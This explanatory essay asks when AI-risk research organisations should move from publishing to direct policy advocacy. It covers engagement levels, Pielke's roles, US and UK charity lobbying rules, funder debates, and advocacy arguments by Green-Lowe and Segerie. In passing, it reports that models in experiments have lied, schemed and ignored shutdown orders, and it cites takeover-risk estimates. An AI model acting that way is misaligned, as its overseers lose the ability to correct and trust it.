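# When research organisations should engage directly in policy advocacy

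## What it means for a research organisation to engage in policy

A research organisation is a body whose main product is knowledge, such as an academic centre, a think tank or a group that tests new technology. Many study problems that governments have to deal with, and must decide how far to try to influence policy. An organisation can publish its findings and leave others to act on them, or it can engage in direct advocacy, which means trying to bring about, change or block a particular policy itself. Nuclear physicists, climate scientists and biosecurity researchers have all faced this choice, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence are now debating it intensely.

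Suppose an institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results. A state senator reads them, writes a bill that would make developers submit their strongest models to outside testing, and asks the institute to endorse it. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a similar provision, which the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026, under which independent evaluators would test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version lacks the provision, and negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by early December. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers proposals beyond Massachusetts, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

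A research institute asked to endorse a bill requiring outside testing has good reason to agree. It knows the evidence better than anyone else involved, and its support might persuade a hesitant legislator. But once it has done so, the bill's opponents can call its next results campaign material. It also has a stake in the outcome, because the law would create work for outside testers like itself.

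### Degrees of engagement

Endorsing the bill is one of several options the institute has, listed below roughly from the least commitment to a particular outcome to the most.

1. Publishing: the institute posts its results and methods for anyone to use.
2. Briefing on request: a legislator's office asks what the results mean, and staff explain.
3. Testifying: a researcher answers questions at a hearing, on the record, including perhaps the question of how to vote.
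4. Recommending a policy: a report concludes that governments should require outside testing, without backing a particular text.
5. Endorsing a bill: the institute puts its name to one text, including clauses on which it has no expertise.
6. Drafting or sponsoring a bill: staff write the clauses, or the institute brings the proposal to a legislator and works for its passage.
7. Campaigning in public: the institute buys advertisements, circulates petitions or asks people to call their representatives.
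8. Spending on elections: it pays to help candidates who favour the policy or to defeat those who do not.

Direct advocacy begins when an organisation recommends a policy, though testimony can be advocacy or not. Forms of policy engagement can be ranked only roughly by how much they commit an organisation. A researcher who corrects a faulty technical definition at a committee's request has drafted part of a bill, but has committed the institute to less than a prominent endorsement would.

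Scholars disagree about whether advocacy comes in degrees. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes writers who treat it as a yes-or-no matter, those who sort it into several categories, and those who see a continuum, such as the climate scientist Simon Donner. Donner's continuum measures how much value judgement a message contains, not how close the messenger is to the vote. A research paper can therefore sit further along it than testimony at a hearing, if the witness reports only measurements.

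METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, is an example of an organisation working on the lower steps. It publishes its measurements so that governments, companies and the public can make informed decisions, and it gives the European AI Office technical assistance under contract. It takes no funding from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models. An evaluator that does only this kind of work can still be drawn into politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has supported much research on AI risk. The critics objected to the evaluators' associates, who would have been the same whichever step the evaluators chose.

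### Pielke's four roles

*The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the science policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., sorts experts another way, by how they affect the range of choices open to a decision-maker. His online introduction to the book's framework, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four ideal types.

The pure scientist does research and has no wish to engage. Pielke doubts that many such people exist, because funders expect research to be relevant to something. The science arbiter answers questions that science can settle, as an expert advisory committee does. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single preferred outcome. The honest broker of policy alternatives clarifies the options or adds to them. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows people where they could go and lets them choose.

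On the scale above, an institute that only published its results would be closest to the pure scientist. One that gives briefings or testimony can act as an arbiter as long as the questions are factual. An institute that makes a recommendation, or takes any step above that on the scale, acts as an issue advocate. The honest broker does not match any single step, because an institute can compare options in a published report, a private briefing or a statement to a committee. If asked about the senator's bill, a broker would compare mandatory outside testing with alternatives, such as testing by a government body or a duty to report incidents, and explain what the institute's results imply for each.

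Pielke's fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, is one he does not recommend to anyone. Stealth advocates push a policy while posing as pure scientists or arbiters, which Pielke calls "the fastest route to pathologically politicizing science". An institute could do this while staying on the lowest step of the scale, by running only the tests likely to make models look dangerous and publishing the results without comment. The scale therefore does not measure honesty, since an open endorsement may mislead people less than a slanted data set.

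In the book's closing chapter, Pielke (2007) calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy and objects only that it is crowding out other roles, above all the honest broker. The online introduction adds two conditions that bear on the institute. First, authoritative committees are best at arbitration and brokering, which are hard for any one person because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy. A small institute whose staff think alike may therefore make a poor broker, however sincere it is. Second, the right role depends on the situation. An expert watching a tornado approach has a different job from one advising on national abortion policy. AI policy has something in common with both cases, because hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, but people disagree about how likely one is and what they would give up to prevent it.

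Some critics doubt that anyone can be a broker in Pielke's sense. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's older idea that all analysis serves some constituency. Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" admits to having a side, as an issue advocate does, but uses analysis to help people solve a shared problem without trying to limit their choices. If Lindblom is right, the institute has a side even before anyone asks it to endorse anything, and the useful question is whether it discloses that side.

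### What the law allows a charity to do

Many American research organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts them from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, they must limit their lobbying and stay out of election campaigns entirely. The Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit in 1983. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), the court reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidise charities' lobbying and had not silenced them.

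By default, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS, the federal tax authority, judges this case by case, considering both the money spent and the hours worked by staff and volunteers. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption and owe a tax of five per cent of its lobbying spending for the year, and managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe the same tax. A charity can instead choose a test based on expenditure alone. For charities that do, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* defines lobbying in detail, and more narrowly than most people would guess.

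Direct lobbying means communicating with legislators, their staff or certain other officials in a way that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Grass-roots lobbying is aimed at the public and must also encourage people to act, for example by asking them to contact a legislator or by naming undecided members. A letter from the institute to senators in support of the testing bill would be direct lobbying. An article in its newsletter that praised the bill but asked nothing of readers would normally not be lobbying. A letter to a regulator proposing a complete set of rules for carrying out a law already in force would normally not be lobbying either, because the definition covers legislatures, not administrative agencies.

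An institute that volunteers testimony against a pending bill is engaged in direct lobbying. There is an exception for technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. The request must come from the committee or the legislature as a body, so a reply to one senator's aide does not qualify if it takes a view on a bill.

The exception that matters most for research organisations is the one for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Such work may argue for a position if it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The regulation gives the example of a study that concludes that a pesticide is extremely harmful and that a pending Senate bill to ban it is a much-needed remedy. The study also names undecided senators. It falls within the exception because it gives the pesticide's advantages too, but it would fall outside if it told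 readers to write to those senators. A fact sheet that leaves out the contrary experiments also falls outside, whatever its tone. The Digital Media Law Project's *Exceptions to the Limitation on Lobbying Activity* notes that the general Treasury rules protect nonpartisan analysis as well, so the protection is not confined to charities that choose the expenditure test.

So the institute could publish a full study that ends by supporting the senator's bill, and send it to legislators on both sides, without lobbying. But if it later mails the study with an appeal to call the legislature, what it spent on the study in the previous six months can count as lobbying, unless it wrote the study mainly for some other purpose. Distributing the study widely without the appeal beforehand is enough to show that it did.

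The rules on elections are simpler. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* rules out donations to campaigns and any statement for or against a candidate, and permits voter education only if it favours no candidate. Two churches and two religious nonprofits challenged the ban. A federal court dismissed their case in March 2026 without ruling on the constitutional question, and they have appealed. The Treasury's planned guidance concerns religious organisations, so the existing rule still applies to research charities. Some charities work with a sister organisation that has more freedom to lobby.

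In England and Wales, the regulator looks at the purpose of political activity more than its amount. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* defines political activity as trying to secure or oppose a change in the law or in the policy or decisions of public bodies. This is wider than the American definition of lobbying because it includes ministries and agencies. A charity may engage in political activity to support its charitable purposes, and may even devote all its resources to it for a time, but political activity may not be its reason for existing. The Commission would refuse to register a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, but would accept an environmental charity that campaigned against the government's airports policy as part of its work. As in the United States, a charity may not support a party or candidate. In its shorter guide,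 *Political activity and campaigning by charities*, the Commission also expects trustees to be able to show that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, including those to the charity's reputation.

In both countries, a research charity can lawfully take every step short of involvement in elections, within limits on amount or purpose, though whether it should is a separate question.

### Two lists of what can go wrong

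Much of the AI debate on that point grew from two informal lists, both by people concerned with longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a top moral priority. Michael Aird wrote one, *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work*, as quick notes for a few research fellows, and described it as mostly a collection of ideas already in circulation. Asya Bergal, named as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in its *May 2021* (2021) grant report, wrote the other in reply to *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, in which weeatquince (2022) objected in August 2022 that the fund seemed almost never to pay for work meant to influence policy. Bergal's list was part of a funder's case for caution. Neither Aird nor Bergal offered evidence for the items, which are best read as hypotheses.

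| Risk | Whose list | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful policies, or bad ones that become locked in | Both | The world |
| An issue becoming partisan | Both | The world |
| Information hazards, chiefly attention hazards | Aird | The world |
| Faster progress in dangerous areas of research | Aird | The world |
| Poor framings that stick | Aird | The world |
| A bad impression of the people involved | Both | The advocates |
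| "Taking up the space" | Bergal | Later advocates |
| More players in a once-small field | Aird | The advocates, who lose influence |

The last column is a simplification. In Bergal's example, policymakers come to regard everyone who worries about AI catastrophe as unrealistic or incompetent. This first harms the people who worry, but it also harms the world if they are right. "Taking up the space" means that later groups feel they should work through an existing project or coordinate with it, so a mediocre early effort can hold back a better one. New players in a field are a loss only if their judgement or intentions are worse than those of the people already there, who are not well placed to assess this.

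In all of the advocates' risks, the organisation that acts bears only part of the harm. If the institute handles the senator's bill clumsily, other groups will get a colder reception the following year. Aird's notes also mention the unilateralist's curse. When many groups can each take an action alone, the one that most overrates it tends to take it, so the action happens too often.

Polarisation occurs when opinion on an issue comes to divide along party lines, either among politicians (elite polarisation) or among voters (mass polarisation). An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. An attention hazard is an information hazard in which the information is already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. For example, a warning about an obscure weapon could lead a hostile government to investigate it. Lock-in occurs when a policy, institution or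 framing becomes so hard to change that it outlasts the reasons for it. For example, a law that wrote one year's tests into statute could keep requiring them long after models had advanced beyond them.

A policy window is a short period in which a change that is normally out of reach can be adopted. Massachusetts has a small one, which closes when the legislative session ends on 5 January 2027. Mendelsohn notes that if the two chambers have not agreed by then, the bill dies and its supporters must start again. Neither Aird nor Bergal listed missing a window among the risks, though Aird added that some policy work should definitely be happening already.

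## The case for supplying research and leaving advocacy to others

Because of these risks, some researchers and funders think a research organisation should leave advocacy to others and supply research that helps policymakers decide without pushing them towards a particular choice. On this view, the institute that the state senator approached would publish its test results, explain them to any legislator who asked, and decline to endorse the bill.

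People who hold this view make four claims. Researchers do not yet know which policies would help. A failed study mostly wastes its own budget, while failed advocacy can damage the work of everyone else in the field. Researchers tend to be bad at politics. And policymakers need some advisers who have no stake in the outcome. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, the institute might be sure that outside testing is a good idea but doubt that its staff are the right people to lobby for it.

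### Not knowing which policies would help

Much of this argument comes from AI governance, which concerns the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI affects society. Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking in the field at the funder Open Philanthropy, made this argument in 2021. Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good projects, partly because its staff could not tell which intermediate goals to support. These are steps, such as a licensing law, that should make a good final outcome more likely. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement about which would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether slower AI progress would be safer.

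Doubt about whether a policy helps at all matters more than doubt about how much it helps. Suppose the institute thinks a rule has a 55 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 45 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm. Getting it adopted is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 units on average. If a study could first show which it would do, the institute would push for the rule only if it did good, and the average would rise to 0.55. Waiting for the study would be better unless the delay cut the chance of adoption by more than about four fifths. If the study gave the right answer only 70 per cent of the time, the average would rise to 0.25, and waiting would be better unless the delay cut the chance of adoption by more than 60 per cent.

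The argument for research first depends on how much research can find out, and how quickly. Muehlhauser was not very hopeful. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had already spent years trying to work out which goals to pursue, and it was unclear whether they had made much progress. One reader replied that hardly anyone had tried the obvious first steps, such as listing the plausible goals and looking for consensus. In late 2022 MichaelA and MaxRa did something close to that for *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). They invited 229 knowledgeable people to say how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied.

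In 2025, after the survey, Marsh still called near-term AI policy confusing in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, and offered only two recommendations with any confidence. Marsh traced each proposal's effects through a scenario of how AI might develop, and some proposals that looked excellent at first did not hold up. *Components of strategic clarity*, an essay on long-term AI governance, attributes slow progress partly to researchers often not knowing what others in the field are working on or which assumptions lie behind colleagues' choices.

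### Muehlhauser's change of position

By April 2023 Muehlhauser was prepared to name some goals. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), he wrote that much had changed in two years and listed measures that might improve the odds of a good outcome. They included licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, compulsory incident reports, clearer liability for harm, and safety testing partly by an independent auditor. Three years later, the Massachusetts Senate passed a measure close to the last of these.

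Muehlhauser noted that many people had been asking for policy ideas after recent advances in AI. He also cited a survey in which half of the responding experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These are reasons to want a policy soon, but they are not evidence that any of his twelve ideas would work. Muehlhauser acknowledged that none had received enough scrutiny, that any of them could do net harm, and that none was detailed enough to implement immediately. He invited readers to help develop the ideas or advocate for them, but warned that his post did not specify exactly what to advocate.

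A footnote in the same post shows how easily such a view can reverse. A year earlier, Muehlhauser had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing, but now weakly expected them to do net harm, because new analyses suggested they might bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Muehlhauser added that further analysis could reverse the view again. An institute that had campaigned for the subsidies in 2022 would have found it much harder to change its mind.

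Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds a good deal of policy work, though mostly work that stops short of a campaign. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, sought policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. It also covered legal research, technical standards, training programmes and general support for established organisations. None of its examples was a lobbying or public campaign, although general support leaves recipients free to set their own priorities. Applicants had to show they understood how their project might do harm. The funder described itself as nonpartisan and expected its giving on AI governance to grow during 2026.

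Coefficient Giving has also begun to move faster. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes how staff approved an initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff now also help to create organisations that they think should exist, and the funder's *Project Tailwind* is a call for people to found them. Muehlhauser's old uncertainty evidently no longer limits spending on research and new institutions. It is harder to tell how much less cautious the funder has become about direct advocacy.

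### When advocacy fails, others pay

The Long-Term Future Fund, which Bergal chaired, drew the line between research and advocacy more explicitly. Its managers explained their reasoning in 2022, in reply to the complaint by Sam Hilton, who wrote as weeatquince. Hilton had worked with the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group of British parliamentarians, and had received the fund's only published grant for influencing policy. Hilton knew of five other applicants. All five looked competent, and the fund had turned them all down. One worked at an established think tank, three wanted to start something similar, and one planned a mass campaign. Some applicants heard that their projects carried serious risks that the fund could not specify, or that an anonymous adviser had vetoed the projects.

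Hilton suspected that funders tried to keep projects safe by looking for very senior leaders they already knew, while policy people worried more about which project to start. The policy people noted that senior figures often bring political baggage and that junior ones attract less notice. Hilton also thought that funders overlooked the risks of refusing to fund a project. A refusal can mean missing a policy window, such as the one that COVID opened, and a habit of refusing could produce a community that only ever did research. Funding can also make a project safer, for example by paying for a good communications officer.

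Bergal accepted much of the description and defended the policy behind it. The fund regularly paid for policy research, but Bergal's bar for projects dealing with policymakers was "much higher", and only about three had cleared it in the previous year. One reason was the downside risks described above. A badly run project affects other people's policy work, so Bergal thought those people had a real stake in the decision and often asked their advice. The bar was higher still for new organisations, because they tend to survive even after a funder decides they are not worth supporting. The other reason was that the field did not have very good concrete requests to put to policymakers, at least on AI.

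Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, was more sceptical still and doubted that policy work aimed at the long-term future had ever succeeded. People in government had often told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly there. Habryka also considered it uncooperative to try to get "our guys into government". Another participant objected that funders had hardly tried policy work, but withdrew the point on learning that Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date had gone to a policy think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Bergal said that Habryka was probably the fund's greatest sceptic on policy and had been the main assessor of almost none of its policy applications.

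The fullest reply came from a participant whom others in the thread called Ian, apparently Ian David Moss. He addressed Bergal's four risks in turn, and Bergal answered.

| Bergal's concern | Moss's reply | Bergal's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful policies | Lobbyists, officials and other rival interests block or dilute most proposals, which also tests them | Very unlikely for most grants |
| Partisanship | Election campaigns are a likelier cause, and even Carrick Flynn's run for Congress had not politicised longtermism | Very unlikely for most grants |
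| A bad impression of the field | An off-putting advocate makes little progress and so does little harm | Advocates leave an impression whether or not their policy advances |
| "Taking up the space" | Governments have many points of access, and no single group can occupy them all | Others hold back because they think someone has the area covered, or feel obliged to cooperate |

Moss's point about rival interests is only partly reassuring, because opponents block proposals that hurt them, which are not always the ones that would hurt the world. The chip subsidies that Muehlhauser came to doubt, for example, had already passed Congress in 2022 with votes from both parties. Opposition also works best as a check when several well-informed groups have competing interests. In a technical field where legislators rely on a few specialists, an error in a definition may go unnoticed.

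Moss also said that funders hardly ever counted the risk of inaction: if the institute does not brief a policymaker, somebody else will, and may give worse advice. In Moss's experience of at least three funders, nobody weighed the probability of specific harms against a similarly detailed estimate of the benefits. Bergal replied that the fund had too little time to do this for every application, and that the rejected projects had not offered large benefits because their policy requests were not very good. Moss agreed that it made sense to judge projects mainly by their potential benefits.

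Bergal conceded that most grants are very unlikely to produce a harmful law or a partisan split. If so, these two harms, the most serious on the list, do little to justify a high bar for the average applicant. Bergal added that they are more likely when a project is unusually good at getting its policies adopted, so they still count against the most effective advocates. For other applicants, the case for a high bar rests on damage to other people's work and on the quality of the requests.

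Hilton returned to that last point about a month later. A database of more than 250 proposals for reducing extreme risks already existed, and in two years of policy work Hilton had never run short of low-risk requests to make about AI, such as asking governments to be cautious about military uses. Hilton estimated that the parliamentary group had achieved roughly one policy change for every £35,000 spent, though this figure does not measure the value of the changes. However, Hilton thought that British AI policy had only a minimal chance of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and expected more from policy on biological risks. The two agreed that AI advocacy was unlikely to achieve much at the time, but disagreed about whether harmless, modest requests were worth making.

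### Why researchers make poor advocates

Researchers may also fail at advocacy because they lack political skills. Niel Bowerman, a physicist who had worked on climate science and helped to found the Centre for Effective Altruism, described such an attempt in about 2014. Over a year, the Centre's staff and associates came up with hundreds of policy ideas and took them to more than a dozen meetings with British ministers' advisers, politicians and civil servants. Policymakers set aside almost all of them. Disaster shelters seemed too weird, higher immigration seemed too unpopular, and farming interests could have blocked larger crates for pigs.

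The group looked more closely at two ideas for informing governments about new technological dangers. One was an international panel on biotechnology risk, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Steve Stedman, a former senior United Nations official, consulted more than fifty experts about it and found none of sufficient standing willing to champion it. Climate scientists had broadly agreed about the problem before the IPCC began, but biologists still disagreed about whether some dangerous experiments should go ahead. A warning could also have brought restrictions on their own work. Stedman returned the unspent grant money. The other idea, a parliamentary inquiry, had a similar flaw, because committees mostly summarise what witnesses tell them and the witnesses would have disagreed. Bowerman called both proposals premature.

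Bowerman had seen climate scientists make a related mistake. For example, a scientist notices that emissions from road transport are rising, decides that they should fall, thinks of requiring some biofuel in petrol, and starts promoting the idea without comparing it with other policies, looking for side effects or finding out who would oppose it. Bowerman recommended "passing the baton", in which the scientist proposes an idea, policy analysts weigh it against the alternatives, and the scientist stays on as an adviser if the analysts like it. The climate scientist Drew Shindell did this for the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, an international effort that the US State Department largely developed.

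The Centre's experience also exposed a weakness in this remedy, which depends on finding someone willing to take over from the researchers. Its staff found it easier than expected to meet senior people and get them to accept that new technologies posed a problem. The conversation then turned to what the government should do, the subject on which Bowerman felt the group had least to say. Officials did not take up the work themselves, because they expected the researchers to do it.

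### Advisers with no stake in the outcome

Even a skilful advocate with a good policy may lose the trust of that policy's opponents. The institute's results are useful to the senator partly because the bill's opponents might accept them too. If every competent evaluator endorses the bill, legislators will have no evaluator whom both sides trust. Moss defends advocacy by describing the policy world as crowded, but this also lends some support to the case for staying neutral. One more advocate among hundreds adds little, while a trusted neutral source may be hard to replace.

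In *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026), the philosopher Byron Hyde argues that political involvement makes scientists less credible, citing experiments on trust and the journal *Nature*'s endorsements of presidential candidates. Hyde accepts that politicised science can still be objective, but objects to the loss of trust. As Hyde put it in Bangor University's *New research argues that science shouldn't get involved in politics* (2026), "It's impossible to do science without public support". An institution that takes up a political cause therefore risks weakening the public trust that other scientists also need.

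Hyde finds the argument that scientists cannot avoid politics insufficient to justify political involvement, except in rare cases where the scientific benefits outweigh the loss of trust. Institutions should put planned political engagement through an ethics review, much as they already do with research on human subjects, and schools should teach people to tell expertise from advocacy.

The exception is narrower than many researchers would want, because it allows only benefits to science to be weighed against trust. An institute that backs a testing law wants to prevent a catastrophe, and would count that benefit even if science gained nothing. Hyde's main example, endorsing a presidential candidate, is also an extreme form of engagement, and American research charities are not allowed to do it. It is weak evidence about an institute that recommends a testing requirement and explains why.

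### The rule, and what would change it

On this view, research organisations should publish their work, brief anyone who asks and set out the policy options. They should advocate for a specific policy only if independent experts expect it to help, people with political experience are available to promote it, and the expected benefit exceeds the harm to the organisation's credibility and to other people's work.

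Those who argue for restraint have said fairly clearly what would change their minds. Habryka would probably have been excited to fund a concrete policy as valuable as removing lead from the environment, which protects children's brains. A colleague at the fund thought people were much less confused about biosecurity policy than about AI policy, and considered it already reasonable to push for some of the proposals in one expert report on pandemics. Bowerman wanted a majority view among experts, which did not yet exist.

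Even without such agreement, urgency could change the answer if delay would remove most of the chance of adoption. Leaving advocacy to others also depends on someone else being willing to do it. Bowerman saw that analysts and campaigners might be too busy or uninterested to take up the Centre's ideas, and concluded that the Centre's own community would then have to learn to do the work.

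## The case for direct advocacy now, and the evidence that it changes policy

By 2025 some people in AI governance thought the field had done enough research and now needed lobbyists. Jason Green-Lowe argued this in a series of essays that May. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which existed to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws and was about to run out of money. In July 2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French think tank CeSIA, made a similar case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Both wanted more support for the kind of work they do, as Segerie openly says, but both had also spent about two years meeting with policymakers, which gave them evidence most researchers lack.

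### A problem of incentives

*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to safe AI is companies' incentive to release models too early. If a rushed model succeeds, the company gets the profit and prestige, but if it causes a disaster, other people bear most of the harm. Customers have to pay to use a model, but a bystander harmed by one would have to sue for compensation, and most lawsuits end in dismissal or a small settlement. Green-Lowe compares AI companies with the carmakers that once sold cars without seat belts. More research would not have made those carmakers install belts, because they had no incentive to do so, and Green-Lowe thinks only political pressure can give AI companies an incentive to make their models safe.

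The policies Green-Lowe has in mind would all require a company to check with someone besides its chief executive before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. That person could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a safety researcher whom the law protects from dismissal. CAIP's own model legislation relied on mandatory private audits, backed by a small government office that could block a release if an audit looked inadequate.

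CAIP estimated that its policies would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. Green-Lowe compares this with the benefit of a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths. At a deliberately low $1 million per life, that benefit is 0.001 × 1 billion × $1 million, or $1 trillion. But a rule that raised the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points would do $1 trillion of harm. The result therefore depends on knowing whether a rule raises or lowers the risk, which is what Muehlhauser had doubted in 2021.

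Green-Lowe thinks this doubt is out of date. Researchers understand why training can give a model goals that its makers did not intend, and in experiments models have lied, schemed and ignored orders to shut down. On this view, we know enough to say that the right amount of regulation is more than zero, and anyone who still thinks a safety rule might do harm should name the harm. The argument is persuasive for regulation in general, but legislators ask an institute to support a particular bill, and a bill can do harm that nobody has named yet. The chip subsidies that Muehlhauser came to doubt are an example.

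### Whether waiting would help

Green-Lowe does not expect waiting to reduce the resistance advocates meet or to make them better at their job, though people who prefer to wait often hope it will do one or the other. Companies will fight a serious bill whenever it appears. They will notice it, since Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024. One reader objected that lobbyists often work for many clients, and that a single firm had represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group. Green-Lowe replied that the number was meant to show only that somebody would notice the bill. Advocates become more skilled by advocating. They also need relationships with legislators and their staff, and writing papers is a slow way to form them.

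Green-Lowe also estimates that a bill introduced in May 2025 with passionate support from both parties might have led to working rules by October 2027. No such support existed, and Green-Lowe expects that building a mass movement first would delay the rules until about 2030. By then the armed forces and much of the economy might depend on AI companies, which would make the companies harder to regulate.

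This timetable is a good reason to start early, but the urgent case for advocacy led CAIP to a strategy that could take years to show any result. In the comments, a reader argued that advocates had already created Republican opposition by taking their ideas to the Biden administration, which put some of those ideas into an executive order. Green-Lowe answered that the mistake was to rely on an order, which needs only one party's support, and that advocates must respect legislators who say no. The reader pointed out that people who think time is short will naturally prefer the president to a slow Congress. Green-Lowe then explained that CAIP had mainly been preparing a bill for Congress to pick up in a crisis, and had not been very hopeful about passing it sooner.

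### Political will and the stages of belief

Segerie's argument starts from known safety measures that companies and governments have not adopted. In ratings by SaferAI, which assesses how AI developers manage risk, the best company scored 35 per cent. A company that copied every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59 per cent. This 24-point gap supports Segerie's argument, because companies could close it without new research. The remaining 41 points are harder to interpret, because they cover things that no company does, and the ratings do not show how many of those are ready to use.

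Segerie blames a lack of political will, and describes how a policymaker might develop it. At Level 0, policymakers know that serious people think AI is a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced that it could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad). At Level 2, they actively push for safety, and at Level 3, they do so even when it requires sacrifice or isolates them. Political will results when enough influential people have moved up these levels. Segerie estimates their number at 100 to 1,000 worldwide, including advisers and journalists as well as ministers.

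Green-Lowe liked the idea but found the steps uneven, and suggested eight stages in a comment. The last column below gives Segerie's nearest level for each stage.

| Green-Lowe's stage | What the policymaker thinks or does | Segerie's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Clueless | Has not heard of existential risk from AI | Below 0 |
| 1. Uninterested | Knows the idea, but not that serious people hold it | Below 0 |
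| 2. Interested | Knows that serious people see a big problem | 0 |
| 3. Privately concerned | Agrees with them in private | 1 |
| 4. Publicly concerned | Has said so on the record | 1 |
| 5. Active | Has taken at least one step to reduce the risk | 2 |
| 6. Committed | Pushes regularly, even at a political cost | 3 |
| 7. Champion | Brings other politicians round | 3 |

The longer version is easier to use as a measure because anyone can check whether a politician has spoken in public, but can only guess at what the politician privately believes. Segerie agreed to the longer version.

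Segerie, who heads CeSIA, roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums were not even at Level 0. The US Congress is further along. Forty members had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), up from a handful in early 2023, although Segerie counts only about three at Level 3. He says the number discussing these topics has doubled roughly every five and a half months. That rate cannot hold for the whole period, because going from four members to 40 in about 40 months means doubling once a year.

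Segerie also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader thought this misleading, had an AI model read all of the submissions, and found that 108 of them, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that the search had been too narrow, but then checked the 64 most likely submissions and found that only about nine mentioned extinction or humanity losing its power. Even organisations that care about these dangers often avoid naming them. About ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to one consultation that named no specific risk, because they feared that officials would stop reading if it did. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

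Segerie uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt compared several possible futures by how hard the world tries to prevent AI systems from taking over. Plan D is close to the present, with perhaps ten people at each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong, properly enforced international agreement that slows development. Greenblatt first put the risk of takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A, a reduction of 84 per cent. Greenblatt later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent, which makes the reduction 58 per cent.

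Greenblatt commented under the essay that the reduction would be significantly smaller than first thought, and would depend on how well governments carried out the plan. Segerie updated the numbers and replied that governments with more political will would carry it out better. If the revised estimate is roughly right, the reduction is still very large, but it depends on achieving the whole agreement, which one organisation can only make slightly more likely. If an institute's advocacy raised the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by one in a thousand, it would reduce the risk by 0.026 percentage points, which might still be an excellent use of its budget. Greenblatt's figures don't show whether its advocacy would have that much effect, or any.

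### Counting researchers and advocates

Segerie and Green-Lowe both think the field employs too many researchers for each advocate. Segerie cites Green-Lowe's figure of about 3.6 researchers per advocate, which comes from a count of 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates working on AI governance in the United States in 2025.

Green-Lowe made the count in a few hours from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. It classed people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in communications or government relations as advocates. Green-Lowe split managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. The count left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and people who recruit or raise money for the field. Green-Lowe did not publish the names, because some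 organisations prefer not to draw attention to their work on AI risk, but offered to show the list to people with a good reason to see it.

Some of these choices affect the ratio of researchers to advocates. Green-Lowe excluded CAIP's own ten staff because they were likely to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Green-Lowe also excluded 64 researchers at three British organisations whose work would often be useful in America, and adding them would raise it to 4.8. If each researcher also spent a tenth of the week on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional, the ratio would be a little under three to one. Researchers outnumber advocates in all of these versions.

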